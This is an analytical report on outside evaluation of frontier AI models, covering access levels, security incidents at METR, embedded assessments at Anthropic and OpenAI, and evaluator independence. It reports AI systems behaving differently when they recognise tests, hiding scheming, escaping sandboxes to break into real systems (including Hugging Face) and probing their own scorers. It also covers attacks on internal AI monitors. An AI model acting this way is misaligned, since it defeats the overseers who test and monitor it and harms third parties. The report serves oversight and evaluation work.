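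Angell and colleagues also found a way to use fewer samples. They changed a model's activations to make an unsafe version that gave harmful answers more often, then sampled from it. To estimate the original model's rate of harmful answers, they weighted each harmful answer by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the unsafe one. For example, if half the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them, the original's rate is 0.5 / 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method can estimate a rate this low from about 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only about a 5% chance of including any harmful answer.

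Deeper access can therefore save time. The method needs token probabilities and some way to create the unsafe version. Changing activations requires AL3, but Angell and colleagues list fine-tuning as an alternative, so AL2 might be enough. So far they have shown that the method works for single answers. It isn't clear that it would work as well for a frontier agent, whose run can involve hundreds of steps and outside tools.

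Another approach is to forecast rare behaviour from a smaller test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each query was to produce a bad response and studied how the highest of these probabilities grew as they added queries. They could predict risks at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. A forecast like this helps with ordinary use, but I would trust it less for an attacker who searches for unusual queries.

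### What more time allows

Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with one to three weeks can usually run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but rarely have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. With 20 business days or more, they can build tests for the particular model, fix faults in them and collect larger samples. Extra information about the model is also of limited use in a short window, because evaluators need time to read it.

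Long windows cost the developer money if they delay a release. The model may also change during the 20 days, which could leave the evaluator with thorough results for a version that nobody will use. A sensible compromise is to give the evaluator an early checkpoint for building and debugging tests, then reserve several days for running the finished tests on the final version. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in roughly this way, but had only two weeks.

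Deeper access can't replace all of this time, because even an evaluator with full access to activations needs time to learn what they mean for a new model. Extra time may not make up for limited access either, since a backdoor may be very hard to find with queries alone.

### Apollo's case for white-box access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) argued that evaluators can no longer rely on queries to find deception, because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. Apollo had studied this with OpenAI by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing passages in which o3 considered whether it was in a test raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who can only send requests and read answers couldn't have run this experiment.

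A model can recognise a test without writing that in its chain of thought, as Mythos Preview did, so reading it doesn't solve the problem. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's rates of 6.5% for unwritten signs that a model recognised a test and 0.8% for written ones. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have access to at least the raw chain of thought, activations, fine-tuning, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer has a tool that suppresses a model's awareness of tests, Apollo thinks outside evaluators should be able to use an equivalent. It proposes that outside evaluators get the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that the outsiders don't need them.

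Apollo is an evaluator, so it has an interest in evaluators getting more access. But its request for equal access is hard to dismiss, because if Anthropic needed activations to reach its conclusion about Mythos Preview, an outsider without them can't check that conclusion. The case seems strongest for questions about how a model is inclined to behave. For questions about what a model can do, Taylor and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning would often be more useful.

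### What developers stand to lose

Developers most fear losing the weights, since anyone who has them can run the model without paying and remove its safeguards. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. This leak is a good argument against handing out copies, but evaluators can do everything in the three Access Levels while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

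Even limited access can expose trade secrets. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that token probabilities could reveal details of a commercial model's design, such as its size. An evaluator who works for several developers might also unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another. Developers can reduce these risks by returning fewer and less precise probabilities, but this also makes the evaluator's estimates less precise.

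Staff time gets less attention, but it may be the most immediate constraint. Staff have to build the access tools, answer questions and watch for misuse, often while the company is preparing a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a single liaison for each evaluation. This would reduce negotiation, but helping five evaluators with fine-tuning in the final week would still be a burden.

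In a project supported by Google, Hurel and colleagues held workshops with developers, evaluators and security specialists to rate the danger of each kind of access. They rated the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous, because someone could use it to insert a backdoor or remove safeguards. They rated queries and evaluation results among the least dangerous overall, although queries can still help someone find ways around the safeguards or train an imitation of the model on its answers. The ratings rest mainly on expert judgment and on incidents that did not involve evaluators.

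This appears to conflict with the claim by Charnock and colleagues that AL2 is unlikely to pose significant security risks, since AL2 includes fine-tuning, which Hurel and colleagues count as changing the internals. The conflict is smaller than it appears because a backdoor endangers customers only if it gets into the version they use. If the evaluator fine-tunes a separate copy and the developer deletes it afterwards, the main remaining danger is that someone misuses that copy during the test. Hurel and colleagues recommend this kind of isolated fine-tuning.

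### Ways to give access securely

| Arrangement | How it works | Advantages | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote interface | The model stays on the developer's servers and the evaluator connects over a network | Large numbers of runs, and the evaluator can use its own tools | Attackers can steal login details, and the developer may be able to see the tests |
| Supervised room | The evaluator works on the developer's premises and equipment | Suits secret documents and direct inspection of the model | Takes travel and supervision, and makes it harder to use outside tools |
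| Secure enclave | Protected hardware runs the evaluator's code on the model and releases only agreed results | The evaluator never sees the weights, and the developer need not see the tests | Harder to set up, slower for large computations, and awkward when a result needs follow-up |

A remote interface is the practical choice for most testing because the evaluator can make thousands of runs through it. The developer can also add functions that return activations or fine-tune a copy of the model without sending out the weights. Hurel and colleagues recommend limiting each connection to what the evaluation needs, recording sessions, and making login credentials expire automatically.

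Supervised rooms make more sense for internal reports and training details, which an evaluator may need to read only once. Evaluators who spend longer working inside a company can also learn things that aren't written down.

Enclaves are the most attractive option in principle because each side can keep its secrets from the other. The developer couldn't train its next model on the evaluator's questions, for example. But some current systems need everyone involved to be online at the same time, and Charnock and colleagues think the technology must become more efficient before developers can rely on it at scale. An enclave also protects only what stays inside it, so if it releases unlimited answers, someone could still use them to train an imitation of the model.

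### When attackers target the evaluator

Evaluators have to protect the access they receive. METR (2026) reported in February that it gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers testing that model see its outputs. Its staff log in with hardware-backed credentials, and most of its services accept only approved devices.

On 31 August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in an app written with AI help silently switched off the login check. An attacker got in and asked one of the agents for its API key, which gives access to a developer's models. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free. The key worked only for public models, and the researcher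 had no access to anything more sensitive.

METR didn't notice the theft sooner partly because its normal work involves huge numbers of queries and frequent odd errors. When an evaluator needs thousands of runs, stolen usage can go unnoticed among them. METR also had no way to set a spending limit on the key at the time. It has since added alerts where it can, and developers could help by setting a separate budget for each evaluation.

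In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models searched METR's public systems for weaknesses, using AI agents to automate much of the work. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database through its public transcript viewer. The database was meant to hold only results from less sensitive models, but it also contained some output from sensitive ones. An independent researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR says that the attackers touched the exposed connection in passing, but that it has no evidence they found the flaw or read any private data.

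METR kept its sensitive work separate, which limited the damage in March, but in May the separation failed because someone had put data in the wrong place. Developers therefore have good reason to ask about an evaluator's security. The incidents are a weaker reason to refuse deep access altogether, since neither involved a developer's weights and METR believes no sensitive information leaked.

An evaluator also has to keep the model contained within the test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how a misconfigured third-party test environment let Claude models, running without cyber safeguards, reach the internet and break into real systems.

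Hurel and colleagues want evaluators to pass a security assessment before they receive access. METR responded to its incidents by hiring a security lead, expanding its work with outside consultants and building a separate system for its public websites. A small university group probably couldn't afford to do the same. If developers make security a condition of access, they should offer such groups a protected environment on the developers' servers. Otherwise, testing will be left to the few evaluators that can pay for their own security.

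## What changes when evaluators work inside the company?

An evaluator can have every kind of access to a model and still know little about how its developer uses it. An embedded assessment also gives the evaluator access to the developer's internal systems, documents and staff, usually at its offices. Charnock and colleagues argued for this in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. By then METR had tried the method at two companies, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to adopt it.

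### What tests of a finished model miss

The harm from a developer's own use of a model depends on three probabilities: that the model attempts something harmful, that the company's security controls fail to block it, and that nobody notices in time to stop it. Tests of the finished model provide evidence mainly about the first.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two companies each run the same model on a million internal tasks a month, and that it attempts something harmful in 1 of every 10,000. Each company faces 100 attempts a month. If the first company's controls block 90% of them and its monitoring catches 90% of the rest in time, one attempt succeeds (100 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the second company's controls block only half and its monitoring catches only half of the rest in time, 25 succeed (100 × 0.5 × 0.5). Tests of the model alone would give both companies the same result.

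An evaluator therefore needs to know which tools, websites and passwords a company gives its agents, and whether it runs them in sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. The company's own figures may not be enough. OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1% of its internal traffic goes unmonitored, but its monitoring did not detect the attack on Hugging Face.

Staff practice also matters because a monitor's warning helps only if someone reviews it in time, and many monitors check an agent's work after it has acted. The people who run these systems also know about habits and gaps that nobody has written down.

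Some problems that arise during training are hard to detect afterwards. Apollo Research has warned that scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing another goal, can increase during training and then become hidden if the model learns to describe its plans innocuously. During one stage of training OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to more than 20%. An evaluator with only the final version could measure the higher rate but not trace its cause.

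Working on site can also be safer for the developer than remote access. The evaluators use company devices, so there are fewer login details for someone to steal over the internet, as happened to METR in March. But they may overhear secrets unrelated to their work. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor, like the one year that some senior American bank examiners must wait before working for a bank they supervised. With a strict enough rule, an evaluator could pose less risk than an employee who can leave for a rival at any time.

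### The first assessments

In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. METR (2026) reported that the researcher found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. None of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought at least one of the vulnerabilities would have been very hard to find without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence that evaluators working inside a company can find problems that remote tests miss.

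The pilot was small, and METR's account does not mention any test of whether staff review warnings promptly. Anthropic received a 26-page report, and only some METR staff could read even a redacted version.

METR also compared four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied internal models and answered a detailed questionnaire about their models' capabilities and how they used and monitored AI internally. Their answers included unpublished information. METR found that the companies differed in how thoroughly they tracked internal computing use. This matters because an agent that obtained computing power unnoticed could keep running without permission. The report drew on the pilot at Anthropic, but METR had not worked inside the other three companies, so it had fewer ways to check their answers.

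The next embedded assessment took place after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the models' behaviour. They planned to spend two days there but needed six, because they had questions about the data and asked for a more complete set of transcripts. The material included about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries, too much for people to read, so the evaluators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The AI-assisted analysis used about $400,000 of API credits.

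The investigators concluded that one of the models' main motivations was to learn how the program that scored their work operated. A count of failed tests would not have revealed this. But the investigators could not query the model involved, so they could not test their explanation by running it again. They also had no direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure, and they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. Their work did inform people outside OpenAI, including the US Senate, which received written testimony about the incident from METR's president, Chris Painter, on 30 September.

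METR and Redwood were also testing OpenAI's monitoring at about the same time, although this became public only in October. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that each organisation sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. They could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site, and the devices it issued never left the premises. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had patched all that affected its production safeguards, but they did not verify the fixes.

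OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluators, METR and Redwood, could not independently disclose what it had removed, so readers of the summary can't tell how much is missing. Both groups said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

### Seven choices

Charnock and colleagues identify seven questions that a developer and an evaluator must settle:

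| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Monitoring of internal agents; security controls and permissions; model alignment | Cover at least these three |
| Information | Internal systems; staff; documents | Use all three, with the same access as internal risk staff or senior alignment researchers |
| Duration | Fixed; flexible; continuous | Continuous |
| Timing | When the developer chooses; at regular intervals; after certain events; unannounced | If continuous assessment isn't yet feasible, regular reviews plus extra ones after serious events |
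| Terms | Access rights; security; independence; legal protection | Agree on all four in advance |
| Disclosure | Nothing; a statement that a review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed public report at least every three months |
| Escalation | No procedure; a senior employee; an oversight body such as the board; a government body | A senior employee first, then the board or its equivalent, and eventually government if these fail |

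Evaluators have the most practice with monitoring. Charnock and colleagues knew of no trial of an embedded assessment of security controls, and developers may resist one because a description of the controls would help an attacker. Assessing alignment is harder still, and evaluators would need expertise close to that of the company's own senior researchers. They could test checkpoints during training, look for training exercises that reward cheating, and ask researchers whether they expect current methods to work in three, six and twelve months.

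Evaluators need several sources of information because each can mislead them. A document may overstate how well a safeguard works, staff may say less when an evaluator is present, and a live system takes time to understand. Developers also take a legal risk when they share documents. A US court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. Charnock and colleagues still want developers to grant any further access evaluators request, or give a specific reason for refusing.

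A fixed period inside the company is easier to plan, but both sides must choose its length before the evaluators understand the systems. Internal systems change often, so the findings can soon be out of date. Evaluators who stay can check whether fixes keep working, but they may grow too close to the company, so colleagues who work elsewhere should review their findings. US nuclear regulators already station at least two resident inspectors at each power plant.

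A developer that chooses when evaluators visit may invite them only when it expects a good result. Regular visits prevent this but give staff time to prepare, and visits after an incident depend on the developer reporting it. Unannounced visits are normal in food hygiene inspections, but they are hard to combine with security vetting and company laptops. A continuous presence avoids most of these problems, which seems a better argument for it than the savings in set-up costs.

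To reassure developers who fear damage to their reputation, Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a company withdraw before the evaluators publish. Such a clause could defeat the purpose of an assessment, because a company could use it to block an unfavourable report. The paper's main recommendations are much stronger: the evaluator keeps editorial control, the developer can redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluator says whether any redaction affects the conclusions. The developer then publishes a plan for responding to the evaluator's recommendations.

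Continuous assessment at one company can also leave less capacity for testing at others, because few organisations can do this work. An evaluator that places staff at a developer may have to take them off pre-release tests elsewhere, and a small evaluator could end up knowing one company well but very little about the rest.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside review team with "ongoing access". The team would get desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

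The companies still had to agree on terms with evaluators, and publication was a sticking point. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, both companies had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and transparency about redactions and limits on access.

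Anthropic announced its programme the next day. The programme has three tiers, and METR, with a team of six, is the only evaluator in the highest. The table combines CNA's account with Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's announcement. A dash marks a point with no confirmed details.

| Tier | Duration | Access | Staff contact | Publication | Redaction |
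|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: SecureBio | — | What a narrow investigation needs | — | Only with Anthropic's approval | Covered by the approval |
| Second: no evaluator named | — | More information than the first tier | — | No approval needed | Anthropic can require it, and the evaluator can challenge it publicly |
| Third: METR, six people | "Ongoing" in Amodei's pledge | Laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk | Anthropic has no veto | Narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly whether a redaction was justified |

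Reports differ on what Anthropic can redact. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as the categories for redaction, but CNA and Infobae say METR doesn't receive this information at all. Infobae also reports that Anthropic considers information about computing power and training too sensitive to publish, so the categories may well be broader than those three.

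Anthropic set out four conditions for evaluating frontier models: expertise, independence from the developer, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. Its first tier does not meet the publication condition. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and cannot publish its review without the company's approval. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. The company is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

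### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with different terms for each of four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI linked the work to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September.

Apollo Research will examine four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions:

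- Training did not reward it.
- Strong tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. METR also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

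The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and the announcements collected in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). A dash again marks a point without confirmed details.

| Assessor | Duration | Access | Staff contact | Publication | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
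| Apollo Research, six people | Four months | Code, data, training results and checkpoints, for agreed claims, models and periods | Only employees OpenAI has authorised, though Apollo can suggest others | Two reports. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain the effect |
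| METR | — | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | — | — | — |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw chains of thought; selected internal tests, transcripts and safety documents | — | Transluce controls the report but cannot publish results on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say if this affected its conclusions |
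| Goodfire | — | Analysis of model internals during training | Works with OpenAI's researchers, the main audience for its findings | Publishes what it learns as the work proceeds | — |

Goodfire's role is the furthest from an outside assessment. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work for OpenAI and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire may well make training safer, but OpenAI would benefit from its help even if nobody outside OpenAI learned anything from it.

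### Is this employee-like access?

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group called Nightingale, thinks OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she objected that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read the staff's Slack messages. She argued that evaluators need to talk to employees because employees point out what an evaluator has missed.

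The rules for Apollo illustrate her point. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who thinks a manager is ignoring a problem would have to let OpenAI know they wanted to talk about it, and some would probably stay silent. The rule on confirming what employees say is easier to defend, because an engineer can be wrong and a casual remark is weak evidence. But OpenAI could have kept that rule and still allowed private interviews, as METR proposed in October.

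Transluce agrees with the critics on the basic question. Its announcement described its access as "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Apollo Research argued for "persistent, deep access" in a 1 October post, linked from its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). It then accepted a four-month pilot limited to agreed claims. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but he concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment. He noticed that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the White House Accord but not Altman's pledge.

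OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and can request statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

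This reply explains why OpenAI might begin with pilots, but not why Altman promised more. OpenAI also had examples to follow. Anthropic had announced broader terms a month earlier, and the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, had published minimum conditions that Transluce will use to document its arrangement.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging restriction. Embedded assessments are supposed to cover models that the public never sees, like the one that helped break into Hugging Face. If Transluce found a serious problem in such a model, it could not publish the result, but it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive an unredacted report. That protects against executives ignoring the finding, but the public would have to trust the committee to act.

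Still, some of OpenAI's terms are better than the criticism implies. METR can set its own priorities within the largest training run, and Apollo will see what the training rewarded. Such access could help evaluators explain why a model misbehaves, which a short test before release rarely does. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined, so readers should be able to judge where the limits affected the result. Transluce expects a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027.

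### The same questions for Anthropic

Anthropic's terms give METR access much closer to an employee's. As far as the published terms show, METR's team can talk to staff without being limited to an approved list, and no one has announced an end date for the arrangement. It is unclear whether the internal tools METR can use include Slack, or whether employees can speak to METR in confidence.

The exclusion of model architecture may be more important than it sounds. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators measure whether a new architecture gives a model more control over its chain of thought, because that control could make monitoring less reliable. METR could still measure this control in a model it can use, but it might not learn what caused it or whether Anthropic's next design would increase it.

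The team is also small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and would struggle just to keep up with its internal documents. He pointed out that large banks, which Anthropic chose as its comparison, have teams of resident examiners and long-established procedures. Krell's company sells security services, but his objection is reasonable. Six people can investigate only a few questions in depth, so if they leave a problem out of their report, they may just not have had time to look for it.

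A METR report of 5 November gives an idea of what redaction at Anthropic can look like. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the work behind the report began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. The report therefore doesn't test the October terms, but it involved the same two organisations and similarly sensitive information.

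According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, using interviews with staff and data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considered that figure very uncertain.

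The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR got 1.9 times on the same kind of benchmark measure, partly because its access to unreleased models let it include newer ones. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that METR examined three internal models that had finished training between July and October, which an outsider testing only public models would have missed.

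Employee-like access gives evaluators more evidence, but they still have to judge how reliable it is. In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, because respondents had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

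Readers could not check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* added that the redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates, and that METR's team had some disagreements about them.

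McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. This is a good reason to withhold the methods that produced the acceleration. It less clearly justifies withholding so much of the evidence on what might slow progress, because one of the report's most important conclusions is that METR saw no significant obstacles in the next 12 months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz complained in particular about the loss of the analysis of possible obstacles.

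Even so, METR published a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public and whose chief executive had just called for slower progress. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further. Based on the report and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, she thought the company appeared to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood. The public could then compare the two judgments, but without seeing all the evidence behind them.

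### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Public accounts of embedded assessments up to late November 2026 name only Anthropic and OpenAI as hosts. Among the other large developers, Google and Meta have come closest, by giving METR internal models and answers for the *Frontier Risk Report*. Both also signed the White House Accord, as did xAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have supported embedded assessments in general terms, but neither has matched Amodei's specific promise of desks, laptops and continuing access.

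Google and Meta could start with a short review of their monitoring, as Anthropic did in March with one visiting researcher. One of Meta's models recently hacked another company during a test. An evaluator inside Meta could check whether Meta would now notice a similar escape.

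## What makes an evaluator independent?

Anthropic doesn't pay METR and can't veto its findings, but it chose METR and can presumably end the arrangement. An evaluator can be independent in some respects and dependent in others, so it helps to ask five separate questions:

- Who selects the evaluator?
- Who pays it?
- Who sets the scope of its work?
- Who controls what it publishes?
- Who can end the relationship?

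An evaluator can be independent in one respect but not in another. Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* announced an agreement with the American institute that later became CAISI. The government had picked the evaluator and would help create the tests, but developers could choose whether to share their results with the institute, so they could withhold a bad score. Scale is also partly owned by a company it might test, since Meta bought a 49% non-voting stake in it in 2025.

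The table applies the questions to Scale and four evaluators from earlier sections.

| Evaluator | Who selects it | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who controls publication | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | METR, within the access it gets | METR, apart from narrow redactions | Presumably either side |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | Not disclosed | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic | Presumably either side |
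| UK AISI | The British government, if the developer agrees | Taxpayers | The institute, within the access it gets | The institute, though some results appear only in system cards | The developer, by withholding its next model |
| Scale AI | The developer, from a government-approved source | Not stated | Scale and the government | The developer decides whether the government sees results | The developer |
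| GAO | GAO | Taxpayers | GAO | GAO | No developer |

GAO, the congressional watchdog, does best on all five, but only because it tested chatbots that were already on sale. An evaluator who wants to test an unreleased model has to give up some independence, at least while developers can choose whether to grant access.

A developer's power to end its relationship with an evaluator gets less attention than payment, but it may matter more. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR wrote that its reliance on good relationships with companies affected how it designed the process behind its *Frontier Risk Report*, including its decision to offer them a "silent exit". After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research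 said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report, though they stood by their findings. METR takes no fees from OpenAI, so refusing payment evidently doesn't remove the pressure.

### AEF-1

Members of the AI Evaluator Forum wrote their own standard for outside evaluations, called AEF-1. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) credits METR staff with contributing to it. SecureBio, which also helped to write it, has published an account of how it applies the standard's five parts:

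| Part of AEF-1 | SecureBio's practice |
|---|---|
| Sufficient access and resources | Requests a version close to the one customers will use and another without safety training, and states in its report if access was inadequate |
| Few conflicts of interest | Sometimes accepts money to cover its costs, never accepts payment that depends on results, and discloses its funding either way |
| Control over the analysis | Chooses its methods and writes its own conclusions, but lets the developer identify confidential information before publication |
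| Transparent methods and results | Reports the tests, tools, model versions and length of access |
| Protection of sensitive information | Withholds dangerous details and protected intellectual property, refuses redactions that would hide a bad result, and states whether redactions affect its conclusions |

SecureBio keeps a set of questions that it shares with nobody, and compares a model's scores on these with its scores on the other questions. If a model does much worse on the unshared set, it may have seen some of the other questions in training.

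These rules bind the evaluator that adopts them, but the developer can still insist on different terms. SecureBio can't publish its current review at Anthropic without the company's approval, which is hard to reconcile with its commitment to control its own reports. This may not formally breach the principles, because they cover assessments of models and SecureBio is reviewing a chapter of a risk report. Evaluators can cite the standard in negotiations, but a small organisation may still accept worse terms to get access.

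### The open letter, condition by condition

The Forum addressed developers directly on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's promise to host outside evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) had more than 100 signatories at publication, and Reuters counted more than 200 by October. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce, all signing in a personal capacity. The evaluators among them would benefit from the terms they ask for, but most of the academics would not. The letter sets five conditions:

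1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and have full editorial control. Frontier companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings. This permits ordinary fees. It could be a problem for Faculty, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's owner, Accenture, announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell services based on Claude.
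2. Each company should host several evaluators with different expertise, and encourage them to report disagreements with one another and with its staff. A company would then find it harder to rely on one sympathetic evaluator.
3. Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and be able to speak to the company's board without a filter. The company gets a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Intellectual property is probably the widest of these exceptions, because the same training method can be a trade secret and the source of a risk.
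4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings. The letter asks for protection from lawsuits and for funding that would survive a harsh report. It doesn't mention the cheapest kind of retaliation, which is to invite someone else next time.
5. Evaluators should have the access of the company's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff, except where it would expose sensitive data about customers and other third parties. Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture falls short of this, as does OpenAI's list of employees whom Apollo may approach.

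A developer could meet all five of the letter's conditions and still choose its own evaluators.

### What prior approval permits

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing excerpts from its contracts with outside testers in November 2025, since few developers have done so. Under the main publication clause, a tester may publish research if the use is not commercial, no confidential information is disclosed without advance permission, and OpenAI approves the publication in writing.

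The excerpt doesn't limit the reasons for which OpenAI may refuse approval or set a deadline for its answer. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has approved independent reports by METR, Apollo Research and others. But as written, the clause would also let OpenAI refuse because a finding was embarrassing, or wait until after the launch to reply. The full contracts may contain limits that are not in the excerpts.

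The definition of confidential information covers the outputs of any model, version or snapshot that is not public on the proposed publication date. Suppose a tester finds that an early checkpoint gives useful help with a biological weapon, and OpenAI then retrains the model and releases it. The tester would still need permission to describe what the checkpoint did, because that checkpoint never became public. The same applies to a model that OpenAI abandons. The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so a tester might not be free to disclose them to readers.

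Another, less restrictive excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts non-commercial research on versions that OpenAI has made generally available. But two years is a long time to delay a warning about a frontier model, and the exemption doesn't cover unreleased versions, which account for most of the value of early access.

Letting a developer approve reports before publication can mislead the public even if every published report is accurate. Suppose ten evaluators test a model and three find a serious problem. If the developer approves the seven favourable reports and only one of the other three, readers will see a problem in one report out of eight (12.5%) instead of three out of ten (30%).

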